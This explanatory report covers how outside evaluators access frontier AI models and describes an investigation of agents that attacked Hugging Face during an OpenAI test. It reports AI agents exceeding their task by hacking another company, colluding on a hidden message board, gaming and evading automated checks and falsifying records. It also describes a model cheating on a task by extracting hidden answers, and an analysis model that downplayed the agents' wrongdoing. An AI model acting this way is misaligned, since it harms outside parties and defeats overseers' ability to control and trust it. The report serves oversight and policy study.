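# What AI labs let outside evaluators examine, and how misuse of their systems is investigated

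## Who evaluates AI labs from outside, and what does access mean?

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Before they release a new model, they test it for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. Several also let outside organisations, known as third-party evaluators, run their own tests. A lab has a stake in the results of its own tests, and outsiders bring methods it may lack. But the lab largely controls what evaluators can examine, including which version of the model they get, how long they have it, what background information they receive, and how freely they can publish. When customers use a released model to do harm, outsiders have even less information, because the lab holds the records of the conversations.

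Outside tests cannot yet certify that an AI system is safe, according to *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* by the UK government's testing body, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). UK AISI's staff consider the science too young for that, but they still value independent tests as a check on what companies claim.

### The main evaluators

Seven organisations matter most here.

- METR (short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, the systems that carry out long tasks on a computer with little human help.
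- Apollo Research looks for deception and scheming, meaning a model that works towards hidden aims.
- Redwood Research is a nonprofit that works on keeping AI systems in check even if they turn out to be untrustworthy.
- SecureBio measures whether models add to people's ability to do biological harm.
- Transluce is a nonprofit research lab that builds tools for examining how models behave, including software for searching records of what agents did.
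- UK AISI concentrates on chemical, biological and cyber capabilities, on autonomous systems, and on how well safeguards hold up under attack.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests cyber, biological and chemical capabilities for the US government.

Outside evaluators differ in what they test and who pays them. *SecureBio AI* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) describes a year spent on tests that go beyond a model's knowledge of biology to examine whether it expands harmful capabilities. METR relies mostly on donations. It has accepted no funding from AI companies and refuses gifts from frontier lab employees, though the labs do give it large amounts of free model use. Google DeepMind pays its outside testers for their time, according to a 2025 comparison of eight labs by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies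 on safety.

That comparison also shows how uneven the practice is. It lists nine outside groups for OpenAI's GPT-5, including a testing team from Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, and two for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Google described its testers by type without naming them. The institute found no mention of outside testing for Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba.

### Four jobs

Outside "evaluation" covers at least four activities, though people often speak of it as one. A group that has done one of them has not necessarily done the others.

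The most familiar kind of outside evaluation is testing a model before release. The evaluator connects to the model, gives it a prepared set of tasks and scores the results. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen published model evaluations from March 2023 to September 2026. Twelve were done in partnership with the developer, and three, all of Chinese models, had no company involvement. Each test covers only the risks that the evaluator chose. In its report on GPT-5, for example, METR did not assess the model's alignment, its persuasive abilities, or the risk of misuse, including help with chemical and biological weapons.

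Reviewing a lab's own risk report is closer to refereeing a paper, since the evaluator judges whether the evidence supports the lab's argument that a model's risk is acceptably low. In March 2026 METR (2026) published its review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by the model Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy, which kept any information removed from the public version at Anthropic's request. Even a report with no redactions can rest on evidence the public never sees. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on a different Anthropic report, notes no redactions that Anthropic asked METR to comment on, but finds that the report relies substantially on non-public material, such as internal test suites and monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up research. To judge the report, METR received a draft of an internal review and answers to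 more than two dozen questions.

METR has also run assessments that go beyond either job. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of AI agents working inside the labs.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and coordinated the attack through an unauthorised message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes an investigation for which two METR staff members and Redwood's chief scientist spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. They mainly asked what the agents did and why. To answer that, an evaluator needs transcripts, which record every action the system took in each run, and preferably the chain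 of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers or acts. Giving a model new test questions is not enough.

The Hugging Face attack was a misalignment incident, meaning that the AI system itself acted against its developer's intentions. Milder cases occur in ordinary testing. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model sometimes cheated, in one task by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR was trying to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that it completes half the time. The estimate was about 11.3 hours if cheating attempts counted as failures, over 270 hours if they counted as successes, and 71 hours if they were excluded, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours for the last figure. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement. An evaluator who received only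 a list of passed and failed tasks could not have noticed the cheating.

Misuse means using an AI system to do harm, as when a customer has a chatbot write malware. The system may be doing exactly what its user asked. Labs look for misuse with classifiers, which are automated filters that label text or behaviour as harmful or harmless, and then investigate the accounts that the filters flag. Outside evaluators do very little of this work. METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its work up to November 2026, includes model tests, reviews of risk reports, attacks on labs' monitoring systems and incident work, but no investigation of misuse by customers.

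UK AISI lists "misuse" first among its testing priorities. It tests whether a model *could* help a malicious person, say with a chemical weapon or a cyberattack. One of its methods is an uplift study, in which people attempt a harmless stand-in task with and without the AI system and the researchers compare how well they do. These tests don't show whether any customer has actually tried to use a model for such harm, or succeeded.

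### The parts of access

"METR had access to the model" can describe very different arrangements. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between access to the model, information about it, and time. The list should also include contact with staff and the right to publish.

Safety training teaches the public version of a model to refuse harmful requests, and classifiers usually block some questions and answers. If this version fails to explain how to grow a pathogen, an evaluator cannot tell whether the model lacks the capability or the safeguards prevented an answer. Evaluators therefore ask for a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse, and for the ability to switch the classifiers off. A determined attacker may well get past the safeguards later, so testing without them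 gives a better idea of the worst case.

Fine-tuning goes further by letting evaluators train the model on additional examples they choose, which can bring out abilities that ordinary prompting misses. Log-probabilities, which show how likely the model is to produce each possible next piece of text, help with studying rare behaviour. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in ten thousand attempts, an evaluator who can only ask questions needs about ten thousand attempts to see it once, while one who has the log-probabilities can calculate the odds of that answer directly.

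The deepest level of access covers the model's internals. These include activations, which are the numbers inside the network while it runs, and gradients, which show how changing those numbers or the model's weights would alter the output. An evaluator can use this access to look for internal signs of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test) or to change the network's internal state and provoke behaviour that no prompt had triggered. Charnock and colleagues point out that a lab can keep the model on its own servers and let the evaluator's tools reach it through an interface.

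Information is the part of access that outsiders most easily overlook. Charnock and colleagues divide it into training data, deployment settings, the lab's internal test results, and safety measures, and distinguish minimal, substantial and comprehensive disclosure of each. For internal test results, the minimum is an attestation, a formal statement by the lab that something is true. OpenAI once gave METR an attestation that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. For substantial disclosure, the lab describes its methods, sample sizes and margins of error. Comprehensive disclosure means full internal reports with transcripts, which outsiders need to check whether a low score reflects a weak model or a weak test.

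Some of the information evaluators need isn't written down, so they have to get it from the lab's staff. UK AISI asks for regular technical discussions, before and during testing, with the company staff who know the model best. Incident investigations depend on staff even more. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to be able to interview staff, run every model involved and read complete transcripts, and it accepts that a full inquiry could take weeks or months. In 2026 labs also began hosting embedded evaluators, who work on the lab's premises with some of the access its staff have.

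How much others learn from outside tests depends on whether evaluators may publish their results. In the 2025 comparison by the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI let evaluators publish freely about tests they ran after a model's release, but work before release fell under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval. Anthropic and xAI allowed publication after a company review that could lead to redactions. OpenAI also kept the final say over what it reported about outside tests in its system cards, the safety documents that labs publish with their models.

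OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation. METR had an informal understanding that the review was only about confidential information, and it reports changing no conclusions because of the review. But METR also says that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and that readers should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

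After some people took METR for an auditor, it wrote that nobody should consider it to have audited GPT-4 or Claude. It described this work, its earliest, as informal pilots or research collaborations. All of the work was under NDA, so METR had no right or duty to tell anyone outside the labs what it found, and there was no formal expectation that the results would affect a release. OpenAI did not let METR fine-tune GPT-4, and METR never had the final version, which was better at solving problems than the ones it tested.

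### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues combine the parts into three Access Levels to give labs, evaluators and regulators a shared vocabulary. They match these levels to the grades of "appropriate" access in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which labs can sign to show that they comply with European law.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
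| AL1, "black-box" | Questions and answers only, but including helpful-only versions, chain of thought, and classifiers on or off | Minimal on most subjects, more on safety measures | At least 20 business days | The versions of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI gave METR |
| AL2, "grey-box" | Adds fine-tuning, log-probabilities and classifier responses | Substantial, including detailed test methods | At least 20 business days | Safety classifiers, with design details and known weaknesses, that OpenAI and Anthropic shared with UK AISI and CAISI |
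| AL3, "white-box" | Adds activations, gradients and full access to classifiers | Comprehensive, including full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | Probing a model's activations for sandbagging, so far only on open models |

The AL1 example fits only in terms of access to the model. OpenAI gave METR the final version, a "railfree" version and the raw chain of thought, all through an interface. This is more access than METR had for GPT-4, but it is still black-box in this scheme because METR could read what the model wrote but could not look inside it.

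As of January 2026, when Charnock and colleagues wrote, no outside evaluator had piloted AL3 on a closed model, one whose weights the lab does not release. The evidence that white-box methods catch what questioning misses comes from models that anyone can download. It is reasonable to guess that the advantage carries over to closed models, but only the labs can arrange the test. Charnock and colleagues recommend AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for models with a significant jump in capability, and AL3 when the release decision depends on the results. They call AL2 "clearly within reach" for frontier labs now.

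The paper concedes that the levels rest on what labs and evaluators have made public, so real arrangements may be deeper or shallower. Extensive access of one kind also does not make up for limited access of another. For example, a backdoor (hidden behaviour set off by a secret trigger) can be very hard to find by questioning alone, even for an evaluator who has the full training data. Similarly, a large set of internal documents is of little help if the evaluator has three days to read it.

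### How long evaluators have had

Time is the easiest part of access to compare, because system cards and evaluators' reports sometimes give dates. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the Substack writer miclchen collected the published figures with the help of an AI model and some spot checks. The table shows the figures for 2025 and early 2026.

| Model and release | Evaluator | Time before release |
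|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About one week for most of the work |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days, with an earlier version |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days in OpenAI's system card, three weeks in METR's report |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks of testing; access began four weeks before release |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | Access began 7 days before release |
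| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | A one-week window |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | A one-week window |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The EU Code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods, and AL1, the lowest Access Level, includes the same minimum. Only the GPT-5 evaluation comes near 20 days, and only if METR's access lasted until release day, which is not clear from the public record. So most of these evaluations gave evaluators too little time to meet even AL1.

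Some labs report longer periods. In the Future of Life Institute's comparison, Google reported that its longest continuous access for Gemini 2.5 Pro lasted between three and five weeks, and xAI reported more than five weeks. Those figures come from the companies' survey answers, and neither company named the evaluators, so outsiders can't ask the evaluators to confirm them. The table also includes only evaluations whose length someone disclosed, and these may not be typical.

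UK AISI sorts its tests into tiers. Automated tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report. Testing by hand, with some attacks designed for the particular model, takes another one to two weeks, and full expert testing, sometimes with uplift studies, takes several weeks. By these estimates, the three working days for Claude Opus 4.6 were enough for the automated tier and little else. The estimates date from before the institute changed its name in February 2025, and its staff may have become faster since. They also prepare as much as they can in advance, including drafts of the report, so that they can start testing as soon as they get access.

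Besides delaying a release, a longer testing window means evaluators start before the model is final. Labs keep changing a model until shortly before launch, so the version an evaluator tests a month early may differ from the product. UK AISI has considered doing most of its work on earlier "proxy" models that resemble the final one, but how closely they must resemble it remains an open scientific question.

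Preparation helps least when evaluators need tests that do not exist yet. Apollo Research received a first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another two days later, ahead of the model's launch on 5 February. According to Anthropic's system card, as quoted by miclchen, Apollo expected the necessary experiments to take a significant amount of time to develop and decided not to give a formal assessment of the model.

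## What could METR examine after the Hugging Face attack?

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, in which each AI agent had to break into a program through one particular flaw. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone. Many of the tasks had no solution, and agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. Roughly 1,200 agents found an improvised message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. Much of this traffic was about tricking the automated scorer. On 11 July agents began attacking Hugging Face's systems to look for clues about the scorer, and about 700 took part. Many of them stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons METR does not know, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

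Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. According to The Decoder, at least a week passed between the first misbehaviour and OpenAI's discovery that its own models were responsible. By then, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. On 24 July, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more details, while OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists that the company was still investigating. OpenAI promised a review with external advisers, overseen by its Safety and Security Committee, followed by a public technical report.

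OpenAI first said the agents had broken in to steal the test answers. Wijk and colleagues, who investigated for METR and Redwood, disagreed about the motive. Many agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible, but within hours of setting up the message board they had worked out how to generate the expected answers. They didn't submit them because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any answer obtained by the wrong method. OpenAI had never turned on such a check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed.

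### What METR had proposed

On 28 July, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI, METR published a proposal for how investigations of this kind should work. Under the proposal, developers would log cases in which their agents act against the intentions of developers or users, and examine the most serious ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead that work or at least review it closely. METR already had 44 such cases on record from its study of agents inside four AI companies earlier in the year.

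Under the proposal, as The Decoder summarises it, investigators would establish which models took part, under what conditions and with which safeguards active. They would also examine how the agents' reasoning developed, whether the agents deceived people or colluded with each other, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. To understand the causes, investigators would ask whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether it had appeared suddenly. They would also assess whether the developer's planned fixes would reliably remove it.

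Questions about causes need much deeper access. METR wanted investigators to search training data with AI classifiers, for instance to count how often similar incidents had happened during training. It also suggested ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data and see whether the behaviour changes. METR wrote that narrower first investigations could still get basic facts to the public quickly. The investigation it agreed on with OpenAI was one of these.

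### The seven questions

The agreement of 29 July limited the investigation to seven questions. Wijk and colleagues call their answers preliminary.

| Question | Answer in brief |
|---|---|
| Which models took part, and were they in use or only on test? | About 95% of the agents ran on a research model not intended for release, and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available |
| What instructions did the agents have? | ExploitGym tasks, with an instruction to use only the specified flaw; agents later took requests and assignments from each other |
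| What were the key actions, in order? | A message board from 8 July, a search for ways into Hugging Face on 10 July, the main attack on 11 July, and a decline from 12 July |
| How did the agents reason, and how did this change? | Many noted that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but went on in order to help the other agents |
| Did agents try to conceal their actions? | Often from automated checks; signs of hiding from people were rare and weak |
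| Did different copies of the models collaborate? | Yes, on large joint projects, with some agents coordinating many others |
| Did the nature of the test contribute? | Yes; its designers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs offer no way in through the intended flaw |

The first six questions have close counterparts in METR's proposal, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. That question is fair because an impossible task gives an agent a reason to look for a way around the rules. A "yes" also suits OpenAI by putting some of the blame on a badly built test. But the published answer also includes some of OpenAI's own choices. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents at once and given some of them budgets large enough to run for many days.

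The bigger difficulty is that the agreement had no matching question about training. The investigators could explain how the test pushed agents towards cheating, but not why these models responded by attacking another company. One researcher told them that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why the agents accepted assignments from strangers on a message board, but following this up was out of scope.

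### The dates and the exclusions

OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July. It said it chose 26 June because a model first gained administrator access that day to Artifactory, an internal store of software packages that its agents used, and 13 July because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place then. Hugging Face's own account and the transcripts support the end date, but the agreement did not let the investigators check whether a model had gained this access earlier.

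The investigators saw almost nothing from the first half of that period. Nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. At their request, OpenAI also gave them one from June, from the agent believed to have gained administrator access first. It shows that agent discovering a message board already in use. For the days between 26 June and 6 July, the investigators relied on OpenAI's attestation that no critical step is missing. A short summary that Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, published the day after the report gives the period in scope as 7 to 13 July, which is closer to what the investigators could examine.

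During the gap, on 4 July, the agents' heavy use of the package store caused an outage. OpenAI opened a security investigation the next day and paused some evaluations while it dealt with the flaw that had given agents administrator access. On 6 July it switched to a fresh copy of the store, which OpenAI says erased the messages on the old board. It approved a restart on 7 July, and the following evening agents set up the board they used for the attack. The agreement did not let METR examine how OpenAI decided that a restart was safe.

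The other exclusions were:

- Earlier incidents in training. OpenAI described some of these in a talk at the Black Hat security conference, where it said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May.
- The later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, which continued after 13 July. By 19 July agents had administrator permissions on a cluster of OpenAI's machines.
- The extent of the security breach, and whether agents using the same board attacked targets unrelated to Hugging Face. OpenAI has said that credentials on four other platforms were also compromised.
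- Whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern of similar incidents.
- Whether the agents would have done more serious harm in different circumstances.
- How the behaviour arose in training, and how OpenAI could correct it.
- How well the safeguards worked. OpenAI had switched off its cyber classifiers for the test, and the investigators think it likely that these would have blocked many of the agents' actions, but they could not assess this.
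- OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies.

METR had listed three of the excluded topics in its proposal a day earlier: the wider pattern, the potential for worse behaviour and the origins in training. These may well matter more than the exact order of events in July to someone who wants to know whether this could happen again.

The end date also makes the evidence from inside the period slightly less certain. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained the administrator permissions described above. The agents could have deleted or changed messages before the copy was made, and the investigators had no transcripts from that week to check. The investigators consider such tampering unlikely, since they never saw an agent succeed in deleting a message and the agents had little reason to try.

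### From 80 transcripts to 1,300

OpenAI originally planned a single two-day visit. The visit began on the evening of 29 July with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and about 150,000 entries from the message board. The investigators asked for more, and OpenAI provided about 200 more transcripts and the full set of 1.2 million entries, most of which were fragments of files. The full set arrived late on the last day. In their first draft, the investigators wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions because they did not know how complete the data were and had very little time with the larger sets.

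OpenAI invited METR back. On 3 August, METR sent OpenAI an optional request for broader data that would show whether METR had seen all the activity relevant to the attack. METR was also willing to go ahead with the data it had, as long as the report described the gaps. OpenAI chose to go ahead without the broader data, saying that it would need substantial additional time to reconstruct everything METR had asked for.

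The second visit, on 5 and 6 August, used the same set of about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the steps in the break-in. Such a search will find agents in the middle of an attack, but it can miss those that prepared it, passed on information or assigned the work. To test how much was missing, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and looked in the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. A complete set would have included every author. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators found the agent that wrote the message in only three of those cases.

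OpenAI then searched in more detail and found authors for six of the fifteen. It also repeated the test on a larger, new sample of 2,000 messages. It picked out about 300 that were clearly about the attack and could trace a quarter of those to the 285 transcripts. Allowing for missed matches, it estimated the true share at roughly 30%. OpenAI confirmed that the records it had supplied left out most of the relevant activity, and then supplied more, which counts in its favour.

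On the third visit, on 15 and 16 August, it provided 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had, bringing the total to about 1,300. This time the selection included every transcript from the ExploitGym runs that mentioned the main message board between 7 and 13 July. When the investigators repeated their test, they traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that had produced them, and they believe six more came from agents in the set. They estimate that these agents account for well over 95% of the activity on the board, but that the transcripts capture only a bit over 90% of it, because many have small parts missing.

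All of the report's graphs and most of its analysis come from the larger set. The investigators could now trace a message from the agent that wrote it to the agents that read it, which let them work out how the large projects had developed and which agents had coordinated them. They learned that a name they had taken for a phase of one project belonged to an agent, usually one of the main organisers. They also found that agents had falsified parts of some records in about 7% of the transcripts, although the cases they saw were small tests and easy to spot.

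If OpenAI and METR had published after the first visit, as the original plan implied, their account would have been based on less than half of the evidence, and nobody would have known how much was missing. Six days on site is still shorter than the weeks or months that METR had said a full investigation could take.

### The missing model

About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that has no public name and that OpenAI calls HPIM, for "highly persistent internal model". The investigators could not query the model. OpenAI said that after the incident it had deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted it from research access, so its own researchers could not use it either.

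METR's proposal had asked for the ability to run every model involved and reproduce its behaviour in similar situations. Restricting access to a model that has just taken part in a large hack is a sensible precaution, but transcripts cannot replace running it, because they only record what happened under one set of conditions. Finding out whether the agents would have attacked Hugging Face without a message board, or with solvable tasks, would require running the model again under those conditions. Wijk and colleagues could use GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, but it accounted for only about one agent in twenty.

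OpenAI also redacted some context about how it had trained and used HPIM, citing intellectual property. From what they learned, the investigators believe that HPIM was neither a "helpful-only" model nor one built deliberately to show dangerous tendencies. The investigation also did not cover whether HPIM might influence released models indirectly, for example by generating training data for them.

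The investigators depended on OpenAI's staff for everything else. They had no direct access to data on the company's systems, but they could request datasets, and OpenAI provided additional data on several occasions. They spoke in some depth with nine researchers, whom they describe as forthcoming.

### An OpenAI model did most of the reading

A single transcript often ran to many millions of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. One million tokens is several novels' worth. The three investigators could not read 1,300 transcripts in six days, so they handed most of the work to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI let them use the model for free, which they estimated was worth roughly $400,000. By the last visit, OpenAI allowed them to process text ten times as fast as at first.

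The AI agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators found them much less reliable than human researchers. One missed a large amount of data while preparing an early graph, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators checked what they could by hand, but individual messages made little sense without a lot of surrounding context, and they concede that they had to defer substantially to the AI.

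GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to favor the agents it was reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face project under a harmless-sounding description. The model's write-up did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the first might have *overstated* the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the plan.

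This matters most for the report's finding that agents rarely tried to hide from people, which is one of its more reassuring results. That finding comes largely from searches by a model that had taken part in the attack. The investigators noticed no lies in the model's analysis but are not confident that they would have caught one. OpenAI's researchers had formed a similar impression of the agents, and their unfinished monitoring for severe deception had found nothing notable. This gives the finding some support, but only from inside the company.

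The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol search every transcript for twelve kinds of behaviour. For three of these, including sophisticated evasion of security checks, they did not have time to read and use much of the analysis from the full set. Without AI help, they could not have done a similar investigation in six days.

### What OpenAI could cut

The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages from agents' chains of thought. OpenAI limited the public version to thirty quotations, again citing intellectual property, so the investigators paraphrased the others in special brackets. The exact wording can matter when judging what an agent was trying to do. In some paraphrases, the investigators marked where they were unsure of the meaning. They left out one passage because it was not among the thirty and they did not understand it well enough to paraphrase it.

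OpenAI had agreed at the outset that METR and Redwood could broadly describe the scope and terms of their work, but it could remove any other non-public information. The public version therefore opens with a statement that, apart from the redactions mentioned in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. The mentioned redactions include the background on HPIM and details about the number of agents and their budgets.

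OpenAI's feedback on drafts, sent at several points in August, went beyond redactions. In response, the investigators corrected errors and made changes to structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. They did not get to see OpenAI's own report, and checking the claims in it was out of scope. The two reports came out together on 26 August. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, covered both reports and what OpenAI still had not disclosed.

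### Objections, and METR's answer

Some critics dispute that the investigation was independent. OpenAI chose the dates, had to agree to the questions, selected the first transcripts, supplied the model that read them and could cut any non-public fact from the result. It can also decide not to invite METR next time. These critics argue that OpenAI gets the credit for outside scrutiny without most of the risk. A harsher objection is that METR should have publicly withdrawn once it saw that message boards had existed before the period it could properly examine.

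Withdrawing would have left the public with only OpenAI's account, and I do not see how that would have served readers better. The three visits also suggest that staying gave METR some influence, since OpenAI invited it back both times it submitted a draft saying that the data were too incomplete. But OpenAI was free to refuse, and METR had no comparable way to press for more on the excluded questions.

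METR says that bringing in outsiders early is very valuable, and that this case "sets an excellent precedent" for independent investigation of misalignment incidents. Wijk and colleagues note that OpenAI shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts while its own inquiry was still going on, and that its staff made time for them during an unusually busy period.

The investigators also acknowledge in a footnote that METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies, and that they were aware that "we might incentivize AI developers not to bring external researchers in" after future incidents. They say this affected judgment calls they made during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their substantive claims and conclusions. It seems reasonable to trust them on the facts while allowing that the report's tone and emphasis may be gentler than they would otherwise have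 been. It is impossible to say how much gentler without the earlier drafts, which are not public.

An investigator with legal powers could examine an incident without depending on the company to invite it back. In comments published by Common Dreams, two experts, Arnold and Llerena, wrote that after a plane crash or a chemical plant explosion, government investigators arrive with the authority to compel evidence, preserve records and tell the public what happened. Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement, and several attorneys general had shown interest. But according to Arnold and Llerena, no government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the technical facts and OpenAI's conduct, and as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so with OpenAI's consent.

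## Why do labs restrict outside evaluators?

OpenAI cited intellectual property when it limited what the Hugging Face investigators could quote and describe. Labs also have to consider security, customer privacy, legal privilege, and the staff time that outside work takes. Reputation presumably matters to them too, though they rarely cite it.

Most of these reasons have some merit, but a lab can use a good reason to defend a restriction that doesn't follow from it. It helps to ask what harm lifting the restriction would cause, and whether a narrower one would prevent that harm. For instance, if the size of a training run is a trade secret, a lab can fairly cut the number from a published report, but that doesn't justify stopping an evaluator from asking whether the safeguards worked.

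### Trade secrets

Anthropic and OpenAI fear that published findings could reveal trade secrets and that evaluators who work inside a lab could take proprietary information to a rival, according to unnamed people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public* (October 2026).

The second fear is understandable because the same few evaluators work with competing companies. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), four rival labs gave METR non-public information for its *Frontier Risk Report*, including how they used their most capable models internally. A careless remark by someone who knows such details could harm a lab commercially.

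There is little public evidence that evaluators leak secrets. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) gives real examples of each security risk it considers. RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, published the framework with Google's support, after workshops and consultations with 39 experts, including some from frontier labs. In one example, OpenAI said that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have used large-scale automated queries to copy the abilities of OpenAI's models, a technique called distillation. In another, US prosecutors accused a former Google employee of stealing information about the systems Google uses to train its models, but neither case involved an evaluator.

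The closest example is Meta's release of its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers in February 2023, after which the full model appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Meta had given the researchers copies of the model, whereas an evaluator who uses a model through the lab's own interface has no file to leak. Ordinary suppliers can also be careless. In July 2025, the press found an open Google Drive folder where the data-labelling company Surge AI had left instructions for work on Claude, including lists of websites to use and avoid. Anthropic said it had not known about the lists, according to Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites*.

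Hurel and colleagues point out that companies disclose few incidents involving frontier models, so evaluators may have leaked material without the public knowing.

How much secrecy a lab can justify also depends on what it is keeping secret. A rival who knows a lab's training methods can build a similar model without stealing the original, so the lab has good reason to keep the details of those methods, including quantities, out of a public report. That risk is a weak reason to exclude training from an investigation altogether, as the Hugging Face agreement did. For example, the search of training data that METR proposed could run on the lab's own computers, and the evaluator could publish only the number of matches.

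Raw chains of thought are sensitive because a competitor could train its own model on them. OpenAI has restricted them before. Lucas Sato of METR wrote that the redactions from METR's GPT-5 report included some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and that none affected METR's conclusions or tone. But training a competitive model through distillation takes far more than a few dozen quotations. A single passage might still reveal something about how OpenAI trained the model, and OpenAI could ask to remove that passage. That risk doesn't explain a flat cap, such as the thirty quotations OpenAI allowed in the Hugging Face report, because a cap applies regardless of what each passage reveals.

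Architecture, the internal design of a model, is the hardest case. Anthropic tells its staff to share information with METR but makes an exception for architectures, which it considers especially likely to leak, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. But a model's architecture can determine whether anyone can monitor it. Labs search a model's chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour, but a model with a different architecture might do more of its reasoning in numbers that people can't read, which researchers call "neuralese". An evaluator who isn't allowed to ask about architecture could miss that change.

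A lab could keep a model's design secret and still tell evaluators how much of the model's reasoning appears as readable text. It could also let them test whether that text reflects what the model goes on to do. The evaluators would have to trust part of the lab's description, but they would at least know there was a question about how much of the reasoning they could read.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

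A dispute over three OpenAI safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, also centred on secrets about architecture. In September 2026 OpenAI's security team called them into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones. According to The Wall Street Journal, the company suspected them of leaking information about its models' internal designs to an outside safety researcher. The security officers saw that some of them had set their Signal chats with this person to disappear. OpenAI fired all three about a week later.

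Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In a post that appears in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired over how he communicated with METR. He said the company gave him no details and put nothing in writing, and that "talking to METR was my job". Balesni said OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property. "I never shared company IP," he wrote in a post quoted in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

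OpenAI gives a different account. In its first statement, reproduced in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the company said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". On 9 October its research leaders added that the investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* carries the full text, in which OpenAI denies firing anyone for raising concerns.

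Outsiders can't settle this because OpenAI has not said publicly what information it believes the researchers shared, and the researchers say they never received a written explanation. The disappearing messages are weak evidence, since people use that setting for ordinary privacy as well as to hide things. In 2024, Woo and Palazzolo reported on two earlier cases of OpenAI dismissing safety staff over alleged leaks, in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*.

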